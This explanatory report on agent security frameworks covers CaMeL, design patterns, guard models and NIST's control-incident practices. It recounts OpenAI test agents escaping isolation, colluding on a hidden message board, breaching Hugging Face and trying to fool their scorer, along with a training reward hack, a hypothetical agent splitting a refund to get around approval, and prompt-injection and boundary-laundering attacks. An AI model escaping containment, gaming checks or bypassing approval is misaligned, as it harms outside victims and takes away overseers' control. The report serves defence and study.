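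CaMeL makes agents less useful. In its developers' published results for GPT-4o, cited by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, it stopped every AgentDojo attack but solved only 54% of tasks when there was no attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own tests found that GPT-4o without a defence solved 83%. Under attack, CaMeL solved 55% and the undefended agent 50%, presumably because a hijacked agent often doesn't finish its real task. Debenedetti and colleagues report in the original CaMeL paper that it uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

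Other tests found different losses in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL again stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 attack-free tasks, while the developers' own system completed 59. The developers ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have put it at a disadvantage. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49 of the same 97 tasks. In at least 17 of the failures, the security policy blocked a harmless task, so a better model would not necessarily have completed it.

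CaMeL also fails when the planning model can't write a suitable program. The model has to write the code that handles a tool's output before that output is available, so developers need to document the exact output format. Stronger models are better at writing this code. Peters-Gill and colleagues report results on AssetOpsBench, a test in which several agents share professional tasks. Running each agent under CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

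The refund agent could avoid most of these drawbacks. Its five-line program is the same for every email, so an engineer could write it once and the shop would need only the isolated model. CaMeL is more useful for an assistant whose user asks for something different every time.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They describe six designs that give up some flexibility for protection. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

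| Pattern | How it works | What a malicious email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Make the model choose the wrong action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the details of a planned call, such as the order number |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and a final step combines the answers | Falsify the answer about that one email |
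| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles outside text only by reference, and a second model without tools reads it | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models, as in CaMeL | Falsify a value or steer the program into an existing branch |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, before the removal |

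A fixed plan can leave serious weaknesses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a computer assistant that has committed to two harmless commands, one to find files and one to move them. An attacker can still get the assistant to find a confidential file and move that file to a public drive. A fixed plan protects well only if each planned action is safe with any input the attacker might supply.

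One of the ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is a furniture shop's chatbot, which answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. CaMeL trusts the user, which would be a mistake here because the user is a customer and could be an attacker. A filter that rejects questions unrelated to furniture doesn't work well, because an attacker can put a relevant and an irrelevant question in the same message. The researchers suggest the action-selector pattern, with a list of requests that an honest customer might make. They also suggest removing the customer's words before the model writes a reply. Customers with an unusual problem will sometimes get a refusal.

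For the refund agent, an action-selector with three choices may be enough: look up an order, request a refund on it, or pass the email to an employee. A malicious email could make the model request a refund that isn't due, but the refund service would deny it. This design provides most of CaMeL's protection with much less effort, as long as the shop doesn't keep adding choices.

### CaMeL's successors

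Agents that operate a computer through its screen are difficult for CaMeL to secure because they normally look at the screen before deciding on each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes a complete plan in advance, with a branch for every situation it predicts. Text on the screen can't add new instructions, but it can mislead the model that reads the screen into choosing the branch the attacker prefers, such as one leading to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues conclude that the design needs additional defences against this branch steering.

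Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any of it runs. CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be resolved or passed on." CaMeLoT translates the program into a map of its possible states, and conventional verification software searches every path for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns the path as a counterexample, which the planning model can use to correct its program.

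In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team's agent, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one. This was expected because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express. CaMeLoT doesn't replace CaMeL, though. It fully reproduced 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies, and most of the others depend on facts known only while the program runs, such as who currently has access to a file. A shop could use both, with CaMeLoT rejecting any program that issues a refund before checking the order and CaMeL checking the actual order when the program tries to issue the refund.

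Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents give each other tasks. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague, Julie. Three agents shared the work, each under CaMeL. The first fetched the data, which contained an attacker's instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the data as untrusted, but put the summary into its message to the third agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source has some request that allows it.

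The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. If the shop had a separate payment agent, the refund agent could tell it to "refund the order in the attached field", but couldn't quote the customer's email in the instruction.

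In the AgentDojo tests for groups of agents, the average attack success rate across the five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all of these tests without security policies, so the agents had no protection against a planned tool call that carried the wrong data.

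## The Hugging Face intrusion and agents that act without instruction

CaMeL and Google's policy engine keep an agent within its limits even if an attacker controls the model's output, but only if the agent cannot break the software that enforces those limits. In July 2026, agents in a security test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without an outsider tricking them into it.

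### The break-in

In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and relied on isolation to keep the test safe. The break-in involved two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

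Agents reached the internet on 8 July. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online. From 11 to 13 July agents used stolen access and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter its production systems. They ran code on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets, took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained production credentials and some internal data. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI says its own customers' data were unaffected.

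Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems, where agents had already gained administrator access. It connected the two events on 20 July, told Hugging Face, began containment and went public the next day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. Heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*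 (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on" them. Axios' wording better describes 27 June, because staff already knew where the activity came from.

The number of agents comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never used the board.

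METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the text. A bigger weakness is that the three investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, because the transcripts were far too long for them to read. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. The message counts come from stored records and are probably close to right, but the account of the agents' goals depends more on interpretation.

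### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could make it accept a faked success. Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

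According to METR, the agents had already worked out the correct answers using a method that broke the test's rules. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject those answers, but OpenAI had never set up such a check. An agent could have cheated its way to full marks by submitting its answer, without attacking Hugging Face.

METR found agents reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined anyway to help the other agents and the shared effort to cheat. Their instructions had also made it clear that they could use only one specified flaw in each target. Fortune (2026) had suggested in July, before METR's finding, that the models may not even have considered their work cheating, which no longer looks right. The article also quoted a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and that still looks right.

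OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools could not set the time. The agent took control of the test machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

### An agent as the source of harm

Most defences against prompt injection assume that harmful instructions come from outside. CaMeL, for instance, lets the planning model write the agent's program because that model reads only the user's request. At OpenAI, the request was legitimate and the problem was the model's own plan. CaMeL would still check each tool call against the operator's policy, but if one of the agent's tools can run any command, the operator has to anticipate a wide range of harmful commands when writing that policy.

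The difficulty with Meta's rule is that developers apply it to the powers they believe an agent has. The test agents were supposed to have no access to sensitive systems and no way to communicate externally, so a developer could have concluded that they complied, but they acquired both powers during the test.

The refund agent could also do harm without a malicious email. Suppose the shop judges it by how many complaints it closes on the same day. A customer is owed $350, which needs a person's approval, so the agent decides on its own to split the sum into two refunds of $175 to avoid the wait. The refund service would block the second payment because it takes the account over its $200 limit. Because this check is outside the model, it works just as well whether the bad idea came from the agent or an attacker.

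But the refund service is software, and an agent that can find new flaws in software might find one there. The refund agent is very unlikely to do so because it has three narrow tools and can't run code. For agents that can run code, OpenAI concludes that no single control should count as fully robust, and that each security objective needs several independent controls. For example, the shop could ask its payment provider to enforce a daily limit on refunds, which would hold even if the refund service failed.

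OpenAI also argues that its normal safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the system prompt and surrounding software from its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier level. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the experiments itself, and even 1% is worrying at the scale of this incident. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and it took only one agent to find the credentials that the others used.

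### Whether existing categories covered it

Two of the earlier frameworks already covered this kind of incident. OWASP's rogue agents category includes misalignment and self-directed action, and the six agencies' behaviour risks include unexpected actions and deception. However, their controls for these risks depend on a boundary that the agent can't breach. OWASP's kill switch, which sits in the network or infrastructure, works only while the agent doesn't control that infrastructure, and by 19 July the agents at OpenAI controlled part of it.

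The agencies recommend testing an agent in a sandbox before deployment and then giving it more autonomy in phases. This order makes sense if testing is the safe stage, but at OpenAI the damage began during testing, when the usual safeguards were off. The agencies were right to recommend putting containment ahead of efficiency, but operators also need a plan for when containment fails.

Signed messages, a standard control, even helped the agents. A signature can establish who sent an order, but not whether the agents should be communicating at all. After a case of mistaken identity on the message board, some of the agents at OpenAI began signing messages on their own. METR counted at least 19 agents with published keys and 429 signed messages.

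Cisco updated its taxonomy of AI threats in 2026 and added a category for autonomy failures. This makes it easier to report an event like the split refund without misclassifying it as prompt injection. The operator still has to write requirements based on the category.

### The definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during agent training and evaluation. They define an "SI control incident" ("SI" is the federal term for AI) as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that undermine the operator's policies, controls or security measures that set the task's limits or ensure human oversight. A "near-miss" stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

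National Law Review contrasts this with the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. Hugging Face therefore had a cybersecurity incident. OpenAI had both kinds, because the agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Control incidents can also happen without hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, so the split refund could qualify if the amount were significant.

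"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to act. This excludes prompt injection and models with a planted backdoor. The twelve refunds of $190 that followed the malicious email would not be a control incident, because the attacker gave the instruction.

The definition is less clear about agents that instruct each other. Many of the agents on OpenAI's message board received assignments from other agents. If the agents giving assignments counted as adversarial sources, some of the 700 attackers would have been acting on an adversary's instructions. It is sensible to treat the group as a whole, since the definition allows for more than one agent and no adversary outside the group was directing it.

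### Ten practices in five stages

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The last column below compares each stage with OpenAI's account of what happened before the practices existed.

| Stage | What the practices ask for | What happened at OpenAI |
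|---|---|---|
| Prepare (practices 1 and 2) | Least privilege, single-use infrastructure, a strict list of permitted network destinations, a fast way to stop agents, and a risk assessment that senior leaders accept | Agents that should have been isolated reached each other and the internet |
| Detect (3 and 4) | Monitoring at several levels that agents can't interfere with, and decoys that reveal an escaped agent | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents |
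| Respond (5 and 6) | Preserved evidence, automatic shutdown, a pause for similar agents and cancelled credentials | On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the test and let it continue |
| Recover (7) | No restart until the operator has verified containment | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day |
| Report (8 to 10) | Notice to affected parties and government, and to the public where appropriate | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

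An inspector can easily check the network list by trying to reach a destination that isn't on it, both directly and through any service the agent is allowed to use. Under the practices, operators should also expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so one successful test of a control isn't enough. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should use AI systems to attack their own controls only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems.

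Shutdown needs a time limit and a rule about who decides. OpenAI has set both for its own tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The pause rule is probably the more important change, because the alert on 27 June led to no shutdown, and an earlier one would have achieved little under the old approach.

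Under the recovery practice, operators should replay the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it. They should also avoid repairs that make later misconduct harder to detect. For example, training a model only to stop writing about cheating might produce a model that cheats without writing about it.

For investigations, the practices recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family check the analysis. METR's work in August, which predates the practices, would not have met the second recommendation, because GPT-5.6 Sol analysed transcripts that included its own. A second model from another company would make METR's findings on motive easier to trust.

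### Outside victims

The co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the practices address the laboratories but neglect the organisations their agents harm. He writes that between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action during training or evaluation, and by his own tally he puts the real number at over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of these victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

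His company has a commercial interest in making potential victims feel unprotected, and nobody else appears to have checked his higher figure. The practices do help victims by asking operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it only passed through them, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. A victim can also treat the event as an ordinary intrusion and follow NIST's existing advice, because the cause makes little difference to the first repairs.

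Victims may be notified very late, though. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI informed Australia 84 days after a breach there, and a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A victim has to find the intruder without help, as Hugging Face did. The practices can do little about this, and a guide for victims would need different controls, starting with their own logs and credentials.

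### When nobody knows why the agent acted

Another objection concerns the distinction between instructed and uninstructed actions. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article on the news site BleepingComputer sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. In the article, a BeyondTrust expert argues that responders usually have to act without knowing an agent's intent. They do have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions, so the expert says they should first ask whose credentials the agent used, a question BeyondTrust's products help answer.

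The argument is still a good one, because an employee who sees twelve refunds go out in a minute can't tell whether the agent is obeying a hidden instruction or has found its own way to close complaints faster. The first steps are the same in both cases: stopping the payments, cancelling the credential and preserving the log. NIST's identity tenets make those steps quicker, because staff can cancel an agent's own short-lived credential without stopping other systems.

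If the email caused the refunds, the shop should look at how the agent handles outside text. If the agent acted by itself, the shop should look at how it measures the agent's success. An operator may settle too early on prompt injection because it is less embarrassing to blame a stranger and leave the event out of the count of control incidents. The shop should therefore investigate both causes until the evidence rules one out.

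The BeyondTrust article notes that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but it doesn't measure how much harm each incident caused, and a company running tens of thousands of agents at once could expect an incident fairly often.

### NIST's plans for incident response

NIST set out its next steps in Internal Report 8621, which summarises a 14 May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

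Workshop participants identified problems that the update will have to address. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that disconnecting one machine may not contain an agent that has access to several tools and services. For example, if the shop unplugged the computer running its refund agent, a stolen copy of the agent's payment credential would still work. Participants therefore wanted containment based on an agent's permissions, and records of both its reasoning and its network traffic.

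NIST also plans to examine whether its guidance on logs (SP 800-92) needs changes for AI, and to set up a community where organisations can compare incidents and rehearse responses. Task Group 8, a separate group within its AI consortium, works on monitoring and containing capable agents and commented on the October practices.

Part B matters most for companies that only deploy agents, because the October practices are written mainly for laboratories. If NIST drops Part B, a shop whose agent split refunds with no attacker involved would have to adapt advice meant for companies testing unreleased models.

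## Where the frameworks agree, where they differ and how far they have been tested

The table compares the seven frameworks or groups of frameworks described so far. The last column applies each one to the refund agent as the shop first built it.

| Framework | Sorts risks by | Mainly protects | Can an inspector check it? | Architecture it implies | Demand on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
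| OWASP | A mix of causes, points of failure and consequences | Confidentiality, integrity and availability, through its severity score | The risk list is mostly advice; the control standard is testable | A separate program approves each tool call | Treat every email as untrusted and check each refund before it runs |
| Six agencies | Privilege, design, behaviour, structure and accountability | Accountability, containment and reversibility | In part, for example limits by resource, operation and time | Ordinary access controls, an identity for each agent and approval points | Keep to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which excludes the present design |
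| Singapore's ARC | What the agent can do, plus its components and design | Private data, accurate information and authorised transactions | Many controls are checkable, but the organisation decides which risks count | A controller separate from the agent executes transactions | Have a person confirm refunds, if they count as irreversible |
| NIST | Use case (overlays); the identity tenets are principles, not categories | Confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability | Not yet, as the agent overlay is unpublished and the tenets set no minimum | Short-lived credentials, with rules and decisions outside the model | Use its own identity and a credential limited to one case |
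| ETSI | Phase of the system's life | Access, data, logs and resistance to attack | 49 of 72 provisions contain a requirement, some of them vague | None specific to agents | Justify its access, analyse the email attack and log each refund |
| Meta | Three powers that are dangerous together | Confidentiality and integrity under prompt injection | Yes, once the developer has identified every power | Sessions that lack one power or have supervision | Give up a power or have something reliable check its refunds |
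| Google and CaMeL | Harm: rogue actions and data disclosure | Integrity of actions and confidentiality | The rules are checkable; the model-based defences need attack tests | A policy engine outside the model; CaMeL also separates planning from reading | Follow the shop's rules on every refund and confirm critical ones |

### What they have in common

The same piece of code would meet a requirement in most of the frameworks. The refund service, which holds the payment credential and checks each request against the order record, would count as OWASP's check on tool calls, the agencies' hard constraint, ARC's transaction controller, NIST's policy separation and Google's policy engine. It probably also qualifies as a reliable means of validation under Meta's rule. The shop could show it to an ETSI inspector as evidence that the system withstands the malicious email. Following several frameworks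 at once may therefore take much less work than their length suggests.

The frameworks also broadly agree that an agent should have little access and that someone should be able to reconstruct what it did, but some are stricter. ETSI requires a log but doesn't require the operator to keep the agent away from it, while NIST's tenets call for a log that the agent can't alter.

The organisations read and cite each other, so their agreement doesn't amount to seven independent confirmations. For example, the six agencies refer readers to OWASP's list, and Meta's rule builds on Willison's. Trying to get a fraudulent refund past the refund service would give better evidence about its security than this agreement does.

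### Attacks or capabilities

OWASP starts from attacks and failures, while ARC starts from what an agent can do. This affects when a company notices a new risk. If the shop lets the refund agent reply to customers, an ARC assessor has to add official communication to the agent's capabilities and score the risks that come with it. A team using OWASP's list has to remember to recheck the ten entries.

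OWASP's list of attacks is better suited to new attack methods, because OWASP can add an entry for them. An ARC assessment is based on the agent's capabilities, which a new attack method doesn't change, so the assessment may look up to date when it isn't. An organisation could use capabilities to decide what the agent should be allowed to do, and the attack list to decide what to test. ARC already combines the two to some extent, since its register includes attacks such as prompt injection through files.

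### A person or a program

The frameworks can differ on whether an employee must confirm a refund. Suppose a customer returns a $15 item and the warehouse scans it. If payments count as irreversible, ARC's mandatory control requires an employee to confirm the refund. Under NIST's tenets, the refund service could pay it without confirmation. NIST's approach is better here because the employee could check only the same warehouse record.

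A person is more useful when the records aren't enough to decide a refund, as when a parcel arrived broken. If the agent suggested 300 refunds in a day and the refund service decided 270 of them, an employee would have 30 left. At two minutes each, those 30 would take one hour, compared with ten hours for all 300.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, supports having users confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions. Like NIST and Meta, it warns that users may approve requests without thinking, which could create "the illusion of oversight". When several agents work in parallel and influence each other, reviewing every output becomes impractical. The brief suggests that people could step in only for consequential, sensitive or uncertain actions while routine steps run automatically. This is similar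 to dividing the work between the refund service and an employee, although the shop shouldn't let the agent decide which cases are uncertain.

### An attacker or the agent itself

Meta's rule and CaMeL are defences against prompt injection. OWASP, the six agencies and Google also consider harm that an agent causes without an attacker. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) treats security as one part of safety, which it defines as preventing harm to people and organisations whatever the cause. In one example without an attacker, a user asks an agent to "Plan my day efficiently" and the agent, which has permission to edit the calendar, cancels a doctor's appointment to make more time for work.

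For a narrow agent like the shop's, the difference often doesn't matter, because the refund service rejects an invalid refund either way. It matters more for defences that look for malicious text, because there is none to find when the agent goes wrong by itself. It matters most for agents that can run code, as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face showed.

### Lists that mix causes and consequences

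*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, objects to flat lists of risks that present prompt injection and unauthorised access as alternatives. It classes prompt injection as a source of risk and unauthorised access as a consequence, so one event can involve both. Much of the trouble with OWASP's list, where the malicious email fits at least three entries, comes from mixing sources with consequences.

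The laboratory gives each incident three labels: the risk source (where the danger came from), the failure mode (what the agent did wrong) and the real-world harm. The original scheme has eight sources, 11 failure modes and ten harms. That allows 880 combinations, though many would never occur.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps the three dimensions, so a company can still compare incidents across agents, but it adds labels for particular kinds of agent. For the personal assistant OpenClaw, these include approval bypass and harm to compliance and auditability. For OpenAI's coding agent Codex, they include malicious content hidden in a project's files.

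With these labels, the malicious email looks quite different from the earlier case in which the agent splits a $350 refund in two to avoid waiting for approval:

| Dimension | The malicious email | The split refund |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Indirect prompt injection | The agent's own failure |
| Failure mode | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action | Approval bypass |
| Real-world harm | Financial loss | Weaker compliance and auditability |

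The customer in the split refund was owed the money, so the shop loses only the proof that someone approved the payment. No category in the original list of harms fit this loss well. The risk source is probably the most useful label for deciding what to investigate.

The dimensions are hard to keep apart. *AgentDoG* itself describes unauthorised access as a harm in its introduction and as a failure in the agent's behaviour in the next section. The laboratory's test data also allow only one main label per dimension, so the label for an attack that combined a malicious email with a tampered tool would omit one of the two sources.

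Baek and colleagues write the four kinds of label they attach to each threat as:

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

The letters stand for the affected surfaces (parts of the system), the boundaries, the security properties and the agent architectures tested. For the malicious email, S would include reasoning and planning as well as actions and tools. B would be the boundary between the agent and its environment, and P would include the integrity of actions and authorisation. The refund agent has a single-agent architecture.

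The last dimension records evidence, so if A doesn't include groups of agents, the reviewed studies didn't report the threat in such a group, though it may still work there. This makes the scheme good for finding gaps in testing, but it is less useful for reconstructing an incident because the labels don't show the order of events. For example, a false note that later causes a payment could get the same labels as a fraudulent payment that the agent afterwards records in its notes.

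### Guard models built on the three labels

The Shanghai laboratory also used its labels to train guard models that check the record of an agent's run for anything unsafe. They check every step, since an agent can make a harmful tool call and then finish with a harmless reply. They also identify the source, failure and harm, which would help an employee decide how to respond to an alarm.

The first versions had between 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The smallest model in *AgentDoG 1.5* has 0.8 billion, and the laboratory trained the new versions on only about 1,000 examples. The laboratory reports accuracy comparable to that of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the models are as accurate outside the laboratory's tests, even a small company could afford to check every run.

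The main test, ATBench, contains 1,000 recorded runs averaging nine turns each, of which 497 are unsafe. Two further sets of 500 runs cover agents like OpenClaw and Codex. The laboratory used its labels to generate both the training data and the ATBench runs, so a high score partly shows that the models have learned the laboratory's own categories. The laboratory also used R-Judge, a test from other researchers, which is a better check on whether the skill transfers.

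ATBench has about as many unsafe runs as safe ones, but most of the shop's emails are legitimate. Suppose one of the day's 1,000 emails is malicious, and a guard model correctly classifies 95% of malicious emails and 95% of legitimate ones. The guard would probably catch the malicious email, but it would also flag about 50 legitimate ones. About 98% of its alarms would then be false, and an employee might soon stop reading them.

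The guard model's check may also come too late. In the laboratory's design for OpenClaw, the guard examines the run before the agent delivers its final response. With the same design, the refund agent could already have sent the money by then. The shop would need to run the guard before each payment, alongside the refund service.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) compares how fully 16 frameworks cover threats to groups of agents. The three researchers work with Crew Scaler, an organisation seeking nonprofit status, and submitted the study to NIST in response to a request for information.

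The threat list started from an 86-chapter description of how agent systems work. Generative AI used this description to propose about 1,700 possible threats, and had to explain how each differed from known risks to a single model. A specialist with an NVIDIA certification reviewed the results. The final list has 193 main items in nine categories, including injection, data leakage, memory poisoning and agent identity.

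Each framework received a score from 1 to 3 for every item:

- 1 for minimal guidance
- 2 for moderate, indirect coverage
- 3 for a direct and specific mitigation

A framework's coverage is the share of items on which it scored at least 2. These were the leading results:

| Framework | What it is | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic security documents | The Top 10 and related guidance | 65.3% |
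| Generative AI Responsible AI Toolkit | A US Department of Defense guide with recommended tools | 62.2% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | A threat list and set of controls from two Amazon Web Services staff | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of attacks on AI systems | 52.8% |
| ENISA's multilayer framework | Guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency | 50.8% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance on managing AI risks | 48.7% |
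| Google's approach | The policy engine and model-based defences | 44.0% |
| GAO AI Accountability Framework | Questions for auditors of US federal agencies | 40.9% |

The US Defense Innovation Unit's responsible AI guidelines scored lowest, at 6.2%. OWASP had the highest score, but it offered direct mitigations for only 28 of the 193 items. It covered another 98 indirectly and gave minimal guidance on the remaining 67.

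Across all 16 frameworks, the weakest category was non-determinism, the tendency of a model to give different outputs for the same input, with an average score of 1.231. Data leakage averaged 1.340 and the exploitation of trust between agents 1.369. The highest average, for memory poisoning, was only 1.578. Every framework got the lowest score on five items. Three of these concern specialised planning algorithms that the refund agent doesn't use, and one is a catch-all for "other" trust risks, so the gaps are probably not urgent for most companies.

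The abstract says that no framework covers a majority of any category, which contradicts the study's own results. OWASP averaged 2.16 on identity. If it had covered only half of the identity items, its average could not have exceeded 2.0, even with the top score on every item it covered. The researchers may have meant that no category has good coverage from a majority of the frameworks, a claim they make under one of their charts.

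### Why coverage is not protection

Nguyen and colleagues did the scoring themselves and mention no independent rater. This matters most for scores of 2, since two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a general rule on access control "indirectly" covers a particular attack. A second rater and a measure of how often the two agreed would show how far to trust the ranking.

The percentage of items a framework covers is a poor measure of the protection it offers. ENISA's framework covers 50.8% of the items but, according to the researchers, contains no guidance on prompt injection, so a shop could follow it completely and still lose $2,280 to the malicious email. GAO's framework contains no specific technical controls, yet its coverage is within about three percentage points of that of Google's, which puts a policy engine between the agent and its tools.

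The 193 items also count equally. Seven concern injection, while 34 concern non-determinism. Perfect advice on injection would add at most 3.6 percentage points to a framework's coverage, although one successful injection can be enough to empty an account. The researchers warn that the threats are plausible but don't necessarily match confirmed weaknesses in any product.

One threat on the list would be relevant to the shop. In an invented scenario, a system raises the limit for automatic approval whenever reviewers approve most of an agent's requests. The agent overstates its confidence in borderline cases, and over six months the limit rises from $500 to more than $1,000. The system then pays out $81,000 a month in inappropriate refunds while its approval rate remains at 91%. The scenario is a useful warning against tying the refund agent's $200 limit to its own approval record.

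The study is a reasonable guide to what to read. OWASP scored highest for design and the Department of Defense toolkit scored highest for development and operation, so a team could use the two together. The study scored only OWASP's and Google's of the frameworks in the opening table, so it doesn't help with most of them. From NIST, it scored the AI Risk Management Framework and a separate profile for generative AI, but not the planned overlays or the identity tenets.

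Scoring a framework's text also doesn't measure how a company applied it. The shop could formally adopt all of OWASP's guidance and still leave the payment credential where the agent can use it. Measuring how well a control protects a system requires attacking the system with the control on and again with it off.

### What researchers have actually attacked

Baek and colleagues looked for evidence of this kind in their September 2026 review of 66 studies. They examined 22 of the studies in which researchers attacked an agent and published some of their material, such as code or attack prompts. They also examined 11 benchmarks, but ten of these came with studies among the 22, so the benchmarks add little independent evidence.

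Most of the tests involve attacks on a model's reasoning, memory or tools, usually with a single agent. Researchers have focused less on complex groups of agents, attacks that span many sessions and attacks that work through the person supervising the agent. The frameworks give advice on all of these, but for the shop there is much more evidence about the malicious email than about a false note that causes a loss three days later, or a misleading summary that persuades an employee to pay.

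The studies also measure attack success differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Suppose the refund agent obeys the malicious email and requests twelve refunds, but the refund service refuses them all. A researcher who counts harmful tool requests would report twelve successes, while one who counts lost money would report none. Both numbers are useful because the first describes the model and the second describes the whole system, and a buyer who saw only one could badly misjudge the product.

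Few of the tests involve attackers who adapt to the defence, although such attackers have beaten filters that blocked every fixed attack. Many also record too little of the agent's state during the run, which makes the results hard for others to repeat. Baek and colleagues limit these findings to the studies they selected. Their review left out studies that released no material, and companies may have tested more than they publish.

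### Attacks on a working research assistant

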